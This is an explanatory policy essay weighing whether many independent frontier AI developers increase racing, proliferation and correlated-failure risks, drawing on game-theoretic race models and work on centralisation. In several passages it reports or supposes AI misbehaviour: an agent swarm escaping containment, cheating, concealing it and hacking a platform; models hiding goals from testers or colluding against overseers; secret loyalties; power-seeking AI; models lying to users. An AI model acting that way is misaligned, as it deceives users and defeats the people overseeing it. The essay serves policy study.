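# Whether keeping many independent frontier AI developers raises racing and proliferation risks

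## What counts as an independent frontier developer, and what keeps their number up

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. As of December 2026, between three and six companies fit that description, depending on how close to the highest level they must be, and all but one are American. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether governments should try to keep the number of developers high. Several independent developers may build systems that fail in different ways, so that one company's model can catch what another's misses. But they may also push one another to rush or skip their own safety checks, and each additional developer is another place where a dangerous system could be built or from which a dangerous capability could spread.

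Suppose a fourth or fifth company at the frontier has a good model now but cannot pay for the computing power its next one will need. It asks the government for subsidised chips and a guaranteed public contract. If the government refuses, the company will probably go back to adapting other firms' models or sell itself to one of the leaders. If the government agrees, the leaders still have a close rival. The country also keeps engineers who can build a powerful model from scratch, which presumably makes them better at spotting flaws in other companies' models.

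### The basic terms

Building a model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict vast amounts of text, code and other data. This produces a base model, which developers then adapt for use with further training, tools and filters. Adapting a base model costs far less than making one, so a great many firms do it but very few make their own.

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published in September 2026, describes a case close to this from that summer, in which OpenAI effectively lost control of a swarm of AI agents. The agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, concealed what they were doing, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

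Correlated failure is the tendency of systems to share flaws or err together more often than they would by chance. Suppose two models each miss one dangerous piece of code in ten. If their lapses are unrelated, both will miss a given piece one time in a hundred. If they have exactly the same blind spot, both will miss it one time in ten, and the second model will catch nothing that the first misses. Most of the safety value of having several developers depends on where real systems fall between those two figures.

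Racing means giving up safety or caution for speed because a rival might get ahead. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from joint restraint but either would lose by holding back alone. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, and Martin thinks the same applies to Google and xAI.

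Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, including actors without safeguards. It can happen through theft, independent invention, or the release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

### Four things that "many developers" can mean

People who want "many developers" may be counting owners, pretraining runs, model families or countries, and the four counts can differ a great deal.

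The number of owners matters most for racing, since companies decide whether to hurry. That number is easy to overestimate from a list of products. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the major models through one set of tests and combines the results in an index, found in October that the top five models belonged to just two owners, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Pretraining runs matter more for correlated failure, because a flaw introduced in pretraining passes to everything built on the resulting model. Any number of owners can build on one run. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said it would release the full weights within days. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that this would let other organisations host and modify the model themselves. Fifty firms could then sell their own services based on K3, and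 a flaw in the base model could appear in all of them.

A model family is a line of models that one developer builds with much the same data, methods and staff, such as Claude at Anthropic, GPT at OpenAI or Gemini at Google. A new pretraining run within a family therefore builds on earlier work. Google's Gemini 4 range has versions named Carbon, Argon, Neon and Hydrogen, which leaderboards rank separately, but the rankings don't show how many pretraining runs produced them.

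The number of countries with frontier developers affects who could regulate or stop those developers. According to an index by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

A single model can have mixed origins in several of these respects at once. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published six small reasoning models alongside its large one, R1. It made them by taking base models that Alibaba and Meta had pretrained and training them further on text that R1 had generated. All six would count as DeepSeek's in a tally by owner, but it is doubtful whether they should count as independent checks on Alibaba's or Meta's models, or on R1.

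So by funding the company, the government in the example almost automatically adds one more owner. It adds another pretraining run only if the company spends the money on one, and another model family in any useful sense only if the company's data and methods differ from the leaders'.

### What the developers share

Even separate companies with separate models have much in common. Some of what they share makes the companies more likely to succeed or fail together, and some makes their models more likely to make the same mistakes.

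Chips, clouds and investors are mostly in the first group. Google designs its own AI chips and many of its rivals buy from Nvidia, but TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced chips for both Google and Nvidia. Cloud computing connects the rivals more directly. Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, reported that SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, earns billions by renting computing power to Google and Anthropic. A breakdown, a quarrel or a political order at one developer could therefore slow two others. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic while training models that compete with Anthropic's. These ties make the companies less free to criticise one another, and less free to act separately than a list of their names implies, though they don't make Claude and Gemini give the same wrong answer.

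Shared data and distillation are the more worrying kinds of dependence for anyone hoping to use models to check each other. Developers train on much the same public web data, so their models start from many of the same errors and omissions, and studies comparing models from different companies find shared mistakes. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is an inexpensive way to catch up because the student learns from answers that the teacher's developer spent heavily to obtain. The student can also pick up the teacher's errors along with its skills. A company that stayed near the frontier mainly by distilling a competitor's model would therefore add to the competitive pressure but provide little independent checking.

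### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong on any list of independent frontier developers. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order was different on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. In the week to 22 November, Google held the first three places there, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Arena votes measure what people like rather than what a model can do, and the differences near the top are small.

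Three more companies have a reasonable claim.

| Developer | Country | Recent leading model | Grounds for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | First on the Artificial Analysis index in November |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Second on the same index |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 points on the same index; first in user votes |
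| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | Fourth in user votes; best score on one of the index's nine tests in October |
| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) | United States | Grok 4.7 | Its earlier Grok 4.5 was close to the leaders in July |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 points in October, 12 behind the leader; best score on one of the nine tests |

SpaceXSI is the company most people still know as xAI. Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX earlier in 2026, and it was then called SpaceXAI. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The company was using the new name on its site by 22 October (SpaceXSI, 2026, *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network*). Its place on the list is the least certain of the six. The Council on Foreign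 Relations counted it among the top four in September, and it launched Grok 4.7 that month (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), but no Grok model was in the top six on the October index.

The number of frontier developers changes quickly, and it depends on the threshold and the tests used. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. At the end of September, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53. Four weeks later, after Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests with harder and more private ones, the same two models were seven points apart, and the best Chinese model's distance from the leader had grown from 3 points to 12. A government that made its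 aid conditional on "being at the frontier" would have to specify the test, and changing the test could change which developers qualify.

Google's year also shows that a company can fall behind and recover. Before September, it had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class. Its previous one scored 30 on the index, compared with 53 for the new one. Google could fund the wait from its other businesses. A smaller company with one product might not survive a gap that long, and in a situation like that, public support could decide whether a developer stays at the frontier.

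The followers' lag is harder to estimate than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It also found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on.

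Amazon's figures also support this. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model, Ergo, and published comparisons. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on one common coding benchmark. On tasks from Amazon's own business, which it had kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6, while Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 39.4. Amazon has a product to sell and a stake in Anthropic, so the exact order should be treated with some caution, but the gap on the private tasks seems real.

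The lag also differs by field. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in tests of cyberattack ability in July, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. Kimi K3 came third on the general index in the same month.

### Policies that raise or lower the number

Amazon entered the field with its own money because it saw a business opportunity, which is an example of the market setting the number of frontier developers. Sustaining that number means deliberately giving public support or protection to companies that competition might otherwise drive out. Governments have several tools that raise or lower the number, whether or not they think of them that way.

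- Competition law can stop a leader from buying a rival or tying it down. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the deals linking Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could restrict other developers' access to computing power and make it costly for the AI companies to change clouds.
- Public computing power lowers the price of staying in. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.
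- National AI projects support domestic developers directly. South Korea picked five teams in August 2025 to build models of their own with state help, and planned to drop the weakest in stages until two were left. Such a project first adds contenders and then removes them on purpose.
- Buying from several suppliers gives the weaker ones an income. By July 2025 the US Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The sum is small beside the cost of a frontier data centre, though a government's custom may also reassure investors.
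- Mergers can bring about consolidation, a fall in the number of independent frontier developers, and governments choose whether to allow them. SpaceX's absorption of xAI changed the owner and left the number alone, since SpaceX had no frontier model before. A purchase of xAI by Google would have reduced the number by one.
- A single state project would reduce it furthest, if it absorbed the private developers or took their chips and staff. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first. Depending on its design, such a programme could replace the companies or simply hire them.

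Nearly all of these tools act on the number of owners. A government that also wants systems that fail in different ways would have to attach conditions to its help, such as requiring a company to do its own pretraining and not to train on a leading developer's outputs. Those conditions make the help more expensive, because copying is the cheapest way to keep up, and without it a company will need more chips to keep its position.

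## The case for keeping several frontier developers

Most people who want several frontier developers accept that competition has drawbacks. They think having only one developer would be worse, because nobody outside that developer could check its AI, replace it or refuse to use it. They worry about the developer's power as well as its models' flaws. A second developer limits that power even if its model is nearly identical to the first's.

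### Checking one system with another

Suppose a developer trains a misaligned model that has learned to hide its goals in testing. The model produces far more code than people can read, so the staff want another AI to inspect the code. If the only capable inspector is a copy of the model, or a successor trained in the same way, it may have the same goals and therefore a reason to approve the first model's work. A model that another company built with its own data and methods may have flaws too, but its inspection fails only if it has the same blind spot or cooperates with the first model against the people running the test.

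Having several developers can also help people resist a misaligned system. If one starts breaking into computers, defenders with a comparable system that doesn't share its goals can look for the same weaknesses and fix them first. This argument assumes that models from different companies differ, which shared data and distillation make doubtful.

### What changes when several projects become one

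In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) with having several. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They use "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one project does pretraining. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as American, which still fits the companies at the frontier.

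Centralising frontier AI development would leave a single project without rivals. That project would have more money, chips and staff than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and incentive to expose its malpractice.

If there were only one project, people outside it would also get less access to advanced AI. A company with competitors has to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, while a sole project can keep its best models to itself. This would matter a great deal if the AI could do research, plan political campaigns or find gaps in the law, since everyone else would have to compete without it.

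Finally, a single project and the government would become less independent of each other. There is only one president, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, and an administration can involve itself much more deeply in one project than in five. The project would also gain access to the state's other resources.

A government could write safeguards into the project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the models, requiring the project to publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson worry that such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling its good models today loses customers to a competitor, whereas a sole project that stopped would only be breaking a rule that few people had the power to enforce.

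Some papers on centralised projects concede part of this case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led allied project, accepts that the plan would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government project could take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a formal ban. It also warns that a careless project might damage national security more than the present arrangement does. If that happened, the government would have no second developer to fall back on.

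A dominant developer might be more constrained than this implies. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* argues that even a company with a runaway lead would still answer to its investors and the firms that supply its computing power, and would need other businesses to turn its models into income. This seems true of today's companies, several of which depend on a rival's money or data centres. The argument is much less reassuring about a state project with public funding and its own chips.

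There is also a moral objection to everyone else depending on the goodwill of the people in charge, even if those people are kind. People who depend on nobody hear less criticism and have less reason to act on it. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, applies a version of this objection to the present leaders in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He says that an institution that controls access to frontier AI can begin to see itself as the technology's governor. He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", while granting that many of the people running these companies are thoughtful.

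### Coups and hidden loyalties

The worst outcome of concentrated power is that a small group seizes a country and keeps it. Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused to help. AI that can do their work would remove much of that obstacle.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways someone might use AI to carry out a coup. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems that obey only one person. Controlling part of the forces might be enough, since the paper notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening. Officials or executives could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, propaganda, cyberattacks or weapons design.

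A quieter method is to build a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a bias that serves the developer or a small group and that testers fail to detect. The model might give slightly slanted advice for years, or follow hidden instructions at a critical moment. A chief executive with the best AI could use it to hide such loyalties in models that ministries and armies later buy.

A rival close to the frontier might find a hidden bias in another developer's model, and would have a commercial reason to announce it. Government inspectors might be just as keen to find it, but few have built a frontier model, and if there were only one project, their best tools would come from the project they were inspecting. This is partly why Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the army, the police and the tax office used different suppliers,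 a secret loyalty in one supplier's models could not reach all three.

Competition can help a plotter too. Hadshar and Davidson admit that a chief executive in a fierce race has a ready excuse for skipping the checks that would expose a secret loyalty. A rival usually sees only what any paying customer sees, which may not be enough to find a well-hidden loyalty. So the benefit of having several developers depends quite heavily on whether they get more access to one another's models than customers do.

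### A single point of failure

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose concentration, though they expect much less dramatic effects from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They are more concerned about what people will do with AI than about it escaping control. They object to nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models.

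Policies that limit who can build frontier models leave fewer models on the market, so more products depend on each one. An attacker who finds a weakness in a popular model can then use it against every product built on that model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

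Restrictions also tend to discourage other defences. A country that relies on keeping AI in a few hands is badly prepared if someone leaks a model's weights, the few developers' alignment methods fail, or an adversary learns to train its own model. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, and that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could be enough to break it.

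This argument favours open weights and wide access as well as several frontier developers, so someone who wants four or five closed companies with strong security accepts only part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging competition and open models could backfire if AI becomes far more capable than people, because it might make such AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

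A single project can also fail by backing the wrong idea. One commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project* gives the example of nuclear fusion, and says that supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government money for about half a century while other designs got little. Another commenter replied that fusion probably had to wait for better magnets and electronics anyway. Still, nobody knows which alignment methods will work on much more capable AI, and one project would presumably pursue fewer of them than five would.

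Davidson adds that it is also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch", although people who want fewer developers tend to assume that one bad developer ruins things for everyone. A single responsible company might find an alignment method that others can copy, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking AI. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

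That comparison assumes that someone succeeds. If each project instead has an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent with two projects, 78 per cent with three and 92 per cent with five. If all five rely on the same methods, that last figure falls towards 40 per cent. With five independent projects there is also a 99 per cent chance that at least one fails, so the case for keeping several developers depends on one success doing more good than one failure does harm.

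Davidson thought this was true by a wide margin for AI at the time and over the next few years, but that it could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. A sceptic in the discussion doubted that a company would give such a valuable method to its competitors.

### When AI systems hold one another back

The arguments so far mostly assume that people remain in charge. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what happens if AI systems seek power for themselves. They suggest that people would be safer with several such systems than with one.

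In one hypothetical case for keeping several developers, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good result. With a large population of systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as members of a coalition, much as small states gain influence through alliances. A system strong enough to beat any single rival might still lose to several of them together.

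A handful of developers would produce only a few independent systems, though, rather than a large population. With five systems, and the same 10 per cent chance that each is aligned, there is a 59 per cent chance that none is. Copies of one model don't help, because they would probably share its values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that long conflict between AI systems could kill human bystanders, and that competition might gradually favour the systems that devote the fewest resources to looking after humans. On balance, they still prefer several systems to one.

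Whether several would survive is a separate matter, and they have a simple model for it. The first powerful system needs some time, A, to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rivals. The second system starts later by a lag, L, and needs time D to prepare a defence. The first ends up alone if

A < L + D

The leader wins even when attack and defence take equally long, because the second system starts late. In one example, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and a single survivor is almost certain. In another, the average lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3 per cent.

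Nobody knows the real values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that attackers in cybersecurity tend to have the advantage when both sides spend little, because they need only one undiscovered weakness. Defenders may do better when they can afford to find and fix nearly every weakness.

The number of developers matters here mainly because it affects how far the second developer lags behind the first. More developers at the frontier should shorten that gap, but those further back add little. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by about seven months on average. A system that far behind could protect itself only if an attack took at least seven months longer to prepare than a defence. A government that wants AI systems to balance one another would therefore benefit more from two or three close competitors than from many developers further behind.

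Close competition may not last, particularly if the leader's AI speeds up its own research. Hadshar and Davidson suggest rules to prevent a decisive lead. One would require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Another would require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model.

### How sure the holders of this view are

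Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralising frontier AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

Their best guess depends on centralising having only small benefits. They expect that China would respond to a single American project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal models. They think the US government could use regulation to limit the worst effects of racing between American companies, and could help several companies protect their models about as well as they need to. A single project looks better if they are wrong about any of these points, or if a misaligned AI is likely to take over, which they think has a probability of under 10 per cent.

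One reader of their post thought the whole case depended on that last estimate, because who holds power over AI matters only if people keep control of it. If they are likely to lose control, the reader argued, the number of projects hardly matters compared with how careful the first one is. An author replied that centralising might also make this danger worse, by intensifying the race with China, and that a permanent human dictatorship isn't obviously better than an AI one.

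The reply shows that a single project might fail to prevent a takeover, but not that several developers would prevent one. That would require AI systems that hold one another back, which seems to depend on short lags, slow attacks and at least one system on humanity's side. OpenAI's loss of control over a swarm of agents this summer makes continued human control harder to take for granted, though it was nothing like a takeover.

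### How many is several?

Almost all of these arguments count against having only one developer, but far fewer support having as many as six. In the example above, the second project raises the chance of at least one success by 24 percentage points and the third by 14, while the fourth and fifth together add another 14. In a later comment, apparently from 2025, Davidson was more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than one and probably better than six.

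The economics may support the same conclusion. As training gets more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, though this need not end in a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson reason that if the income from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market equally and still cover their costs. A government that wanted only two or three developers might need to do little more than block mergers between them, but keeping six would probably take continuing support.

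If there are only two or three developers, they can act together. One reader of the Forethought post describes how this might happen without any agreement. Suppose it costs $10 million to set up a service selling access to a model, and a lone seller would earn $100 million. If several companies sell, competition pushes the price down to the running cost and each loses its $10 million. So all of them might keep their best models to themselves, leaving the public no better off than with a single project. The same reader concluded that this was unlikely, because setting up a service may be cheap and the first seller can keep an advantage even after others catch up, and the crowded launches of 2026 fit that judgement.

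Collusion over power is harder to rule out. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, imagines the three largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government that uses it for surveillance. Competition among the three would not stop this if they all wanted the contract. The companies might also keep quiet about one another's failings, particularly where they share investors or rent each other's data centres.

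Customers could also undo much of the benefit. Windows had competitors in the 2000s, but most people used Windows, and worms still spread. In the discussion under the Forethought post, one participant observed that by 2025 several companies had released models that blatantly lied to their users, and that many customers, including that participant, had switched to them because they were more capable. A misaligned model that behaves well in everyday use would give customers even less reason to leave.

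If most of the economy runs on whichever model is best that month, one flaw can spread almost as widely as it would with a single developer. The other companies would still be useful as replacements once somebody found the flaw, provided customers could switch quickly and the damage was reversible. Governments can reduce the risk in their own critical systems by running different models side by side, though this costs more and sometimes means buying the second-best one.

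## The case for fewer developers: what models of the race show

People who want fewer frontier developers expect each additional one to increase racing and proliferation and to add another chance of a dangerously misaligned system. If one disaster is enough to ruin everyone, safety in a world with six developers depends on all six being careful.

OpenAI's Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, expresses concern that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches there, says, "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes."

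Many people who fear a race would rather slow every developer down than reduce the number of developers. Whether the number itself matters is partly a question for game theory, and researchers have built several relevant models. In general, adding developers increases the danger in these models, but the reasons differ, and in one model adding developers can reduce it.

### Cutting corners to finish first

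In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

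The capability range μ sets how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, the worst team can match the best by dropping all its precautions, but when μ is 6, doing so closes only a sixth of the gap, so there is less to gain.

Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to another team. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

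Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
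- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

As long as the gain is larger, every team keeps cutting its precautions. They stop when se/μ = 1/n, which means that s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five.

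Adding teams strengthens the incentive to cut corners here, because it lowers each team's expected loss from doing so. Cutting a corner improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and a team with four rivals expects to win only one time in five.

Enmity and the number of teams are also interchangeable in the formula, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust or agreeing on common aims, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge.

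A lone team has no rivals to beat, so in this model it takes full precautions and never causes a disaster. This assumption favors monopoly, because a real developer without rivals could still cause one if it didn't know how to make its AI safe or if its managers were impatient.

### When more teams make the race safer

The results change when teams know more. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

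| What each team knows | Capability range μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 6 | 8.1% | 18.7% |

In the fifth row, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by three quarters. A team that knows only its own capability takes full precautions if that capability is at least en − e + 1, and otherwise cuts corners. This threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so having more rivals still makes each team more willing to take risks.

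But a disaster requires the winner to cut corners, and because the most capable team always wins, this happens only when every team is below the threshold. With μ at 6 and two teams, each has a one-in-four chance of being below the threshold, and both are below it one time in sixteen. With five teams, each has a one-in-two chance, but all five are below it only one time in thirty-two. The winner also tends to be closer to the threshold with five teams, so it is usually less reckless.

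For these two team sizes, the reversal begins when μ is about 3.8, meaning the gap between the best and worst teams is worth nearly four times as much as dropping every precaution. That might be true of AI, where skill and computing power matter a lot, but nobody has measured it.

The reversal also requires secrecy, because more teams always raise the risk when every team knows everyone's capability. Frontier developers today are probably closer to this open case, since outside testers compare their released models on the same tests, though a company can still keep an unreleased model secret.

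When capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most careful the leader can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With e at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, and there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With the same e and a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader takes full precautions.

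More teams therefore increase the danger only by making it more likely that one is close behind the leader. Keeping a company in business when it is far behind the top two would hardly affect the race, but helping it catch up or merging the top two would.

In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to two of the assumptions behind these results. One is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners does less to improve a team's chances, and the race is generally less dangerous. The other is that only the winner's AI can do harm. They find that the more the loser's lack of safety contributes to the risk, the more dangerous the race becomes. Losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and each team can rely on the other's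 precautions instead of taking its own.

They model only two teams, but their second objection seems to refute the reversal. In the example with μ at 6, an average of 0.5 teams cut corners when there are two teams, and 2.5 do when there are five. If every team finished its AI, still chose the same precautions and could cause a disaster on its own, the risk would rise from 23 per cent with two teams to 76 per cent with five. The real world is closer to this, because companies that come second also release their models.

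### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

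As a made-up example, suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power. Two firms with 50 each might use 20 for speed and 30 for safety. If five firms share the same 100 units, each has 20 and might use 12 for speed and 8 for safety. The industry's total for speed rises from 40 to 60, and whichever firm wins has 8 units of safety work behind its AI instead of 30. Part of that drop comes from dividing the computing power among more firms rather than from hurrying, and the drop would be smaller if the firms shared their safety research.

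Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer firms than this, but if there are more, the race is so careless that a firm expects to lose from achieving AGI and races anyway. As Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy article, a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

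Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to its rivals, while doom is worth −200 to every firm. If the chance of doom is 20 per cent, achieving AGI is worth 80 − 40, or 40. If competition pushes that chance up to 40 per cent, it is worth 60 − 80, or −20. A firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it, the firm can expect −80, so being first is still better than being second. In this example, the critical size is the number of firms at which the chance of doom passes one third. That number depends on the stakes and on how hard safety is, so the model doesn't give a single figure that applies everywhere.

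Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It can also lower the chance of doom when the number of firms is below the critical size, but it raises that chance when the number is above it. A plausible explanation is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, so it spends some of the extra money on safety, while a firm that expects to lose either way has much less to protect and spends the money on trying to be first.

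If a government gives subsidised chips to a fourth or fifth company, it adds resources, which might help if the field is small enough. It also keeps a competitor in the race, which does harm in this model. Dziuda suggests that governments could instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, giving them "room to pursue both safety and new capability".

How far this applies depends on whether resources are fixed. The supply of advanced chips is hard to increase over a year or so, so chips that go to a new developer are unavailable to others. But a new developer can bring new money. Amazon paid for Ergo out of its own funds, which Anthropic or OpenAI probably would not have had if Amazon had stayed out.

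### How much safety a month of delay must buy

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Five per cent always goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

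Going more slowly has a benefit, because safety knowledge builds up with time and a developer reaches each level of capability knowing more. It also has a cost, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous models. In Gan's baseline the benefit is larger, so another month of delay reduces the total danger. The question is how large a reduction a developer wants before it will accept the delay. Gan calls this amount the hurdle, and for a racing developer it is

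Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers. The discount rate r, 0.25 per cent a month, is the share of a payoff's value that a developer loses by receiving it a month later. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, and each company's work accounts for 1/N of the danger. If one company delays by a month, it removes only 1/N of the danger that an industry-wide delay would remove. To make up for that company's loss of r, the industry-wide reduction has to be Nr.

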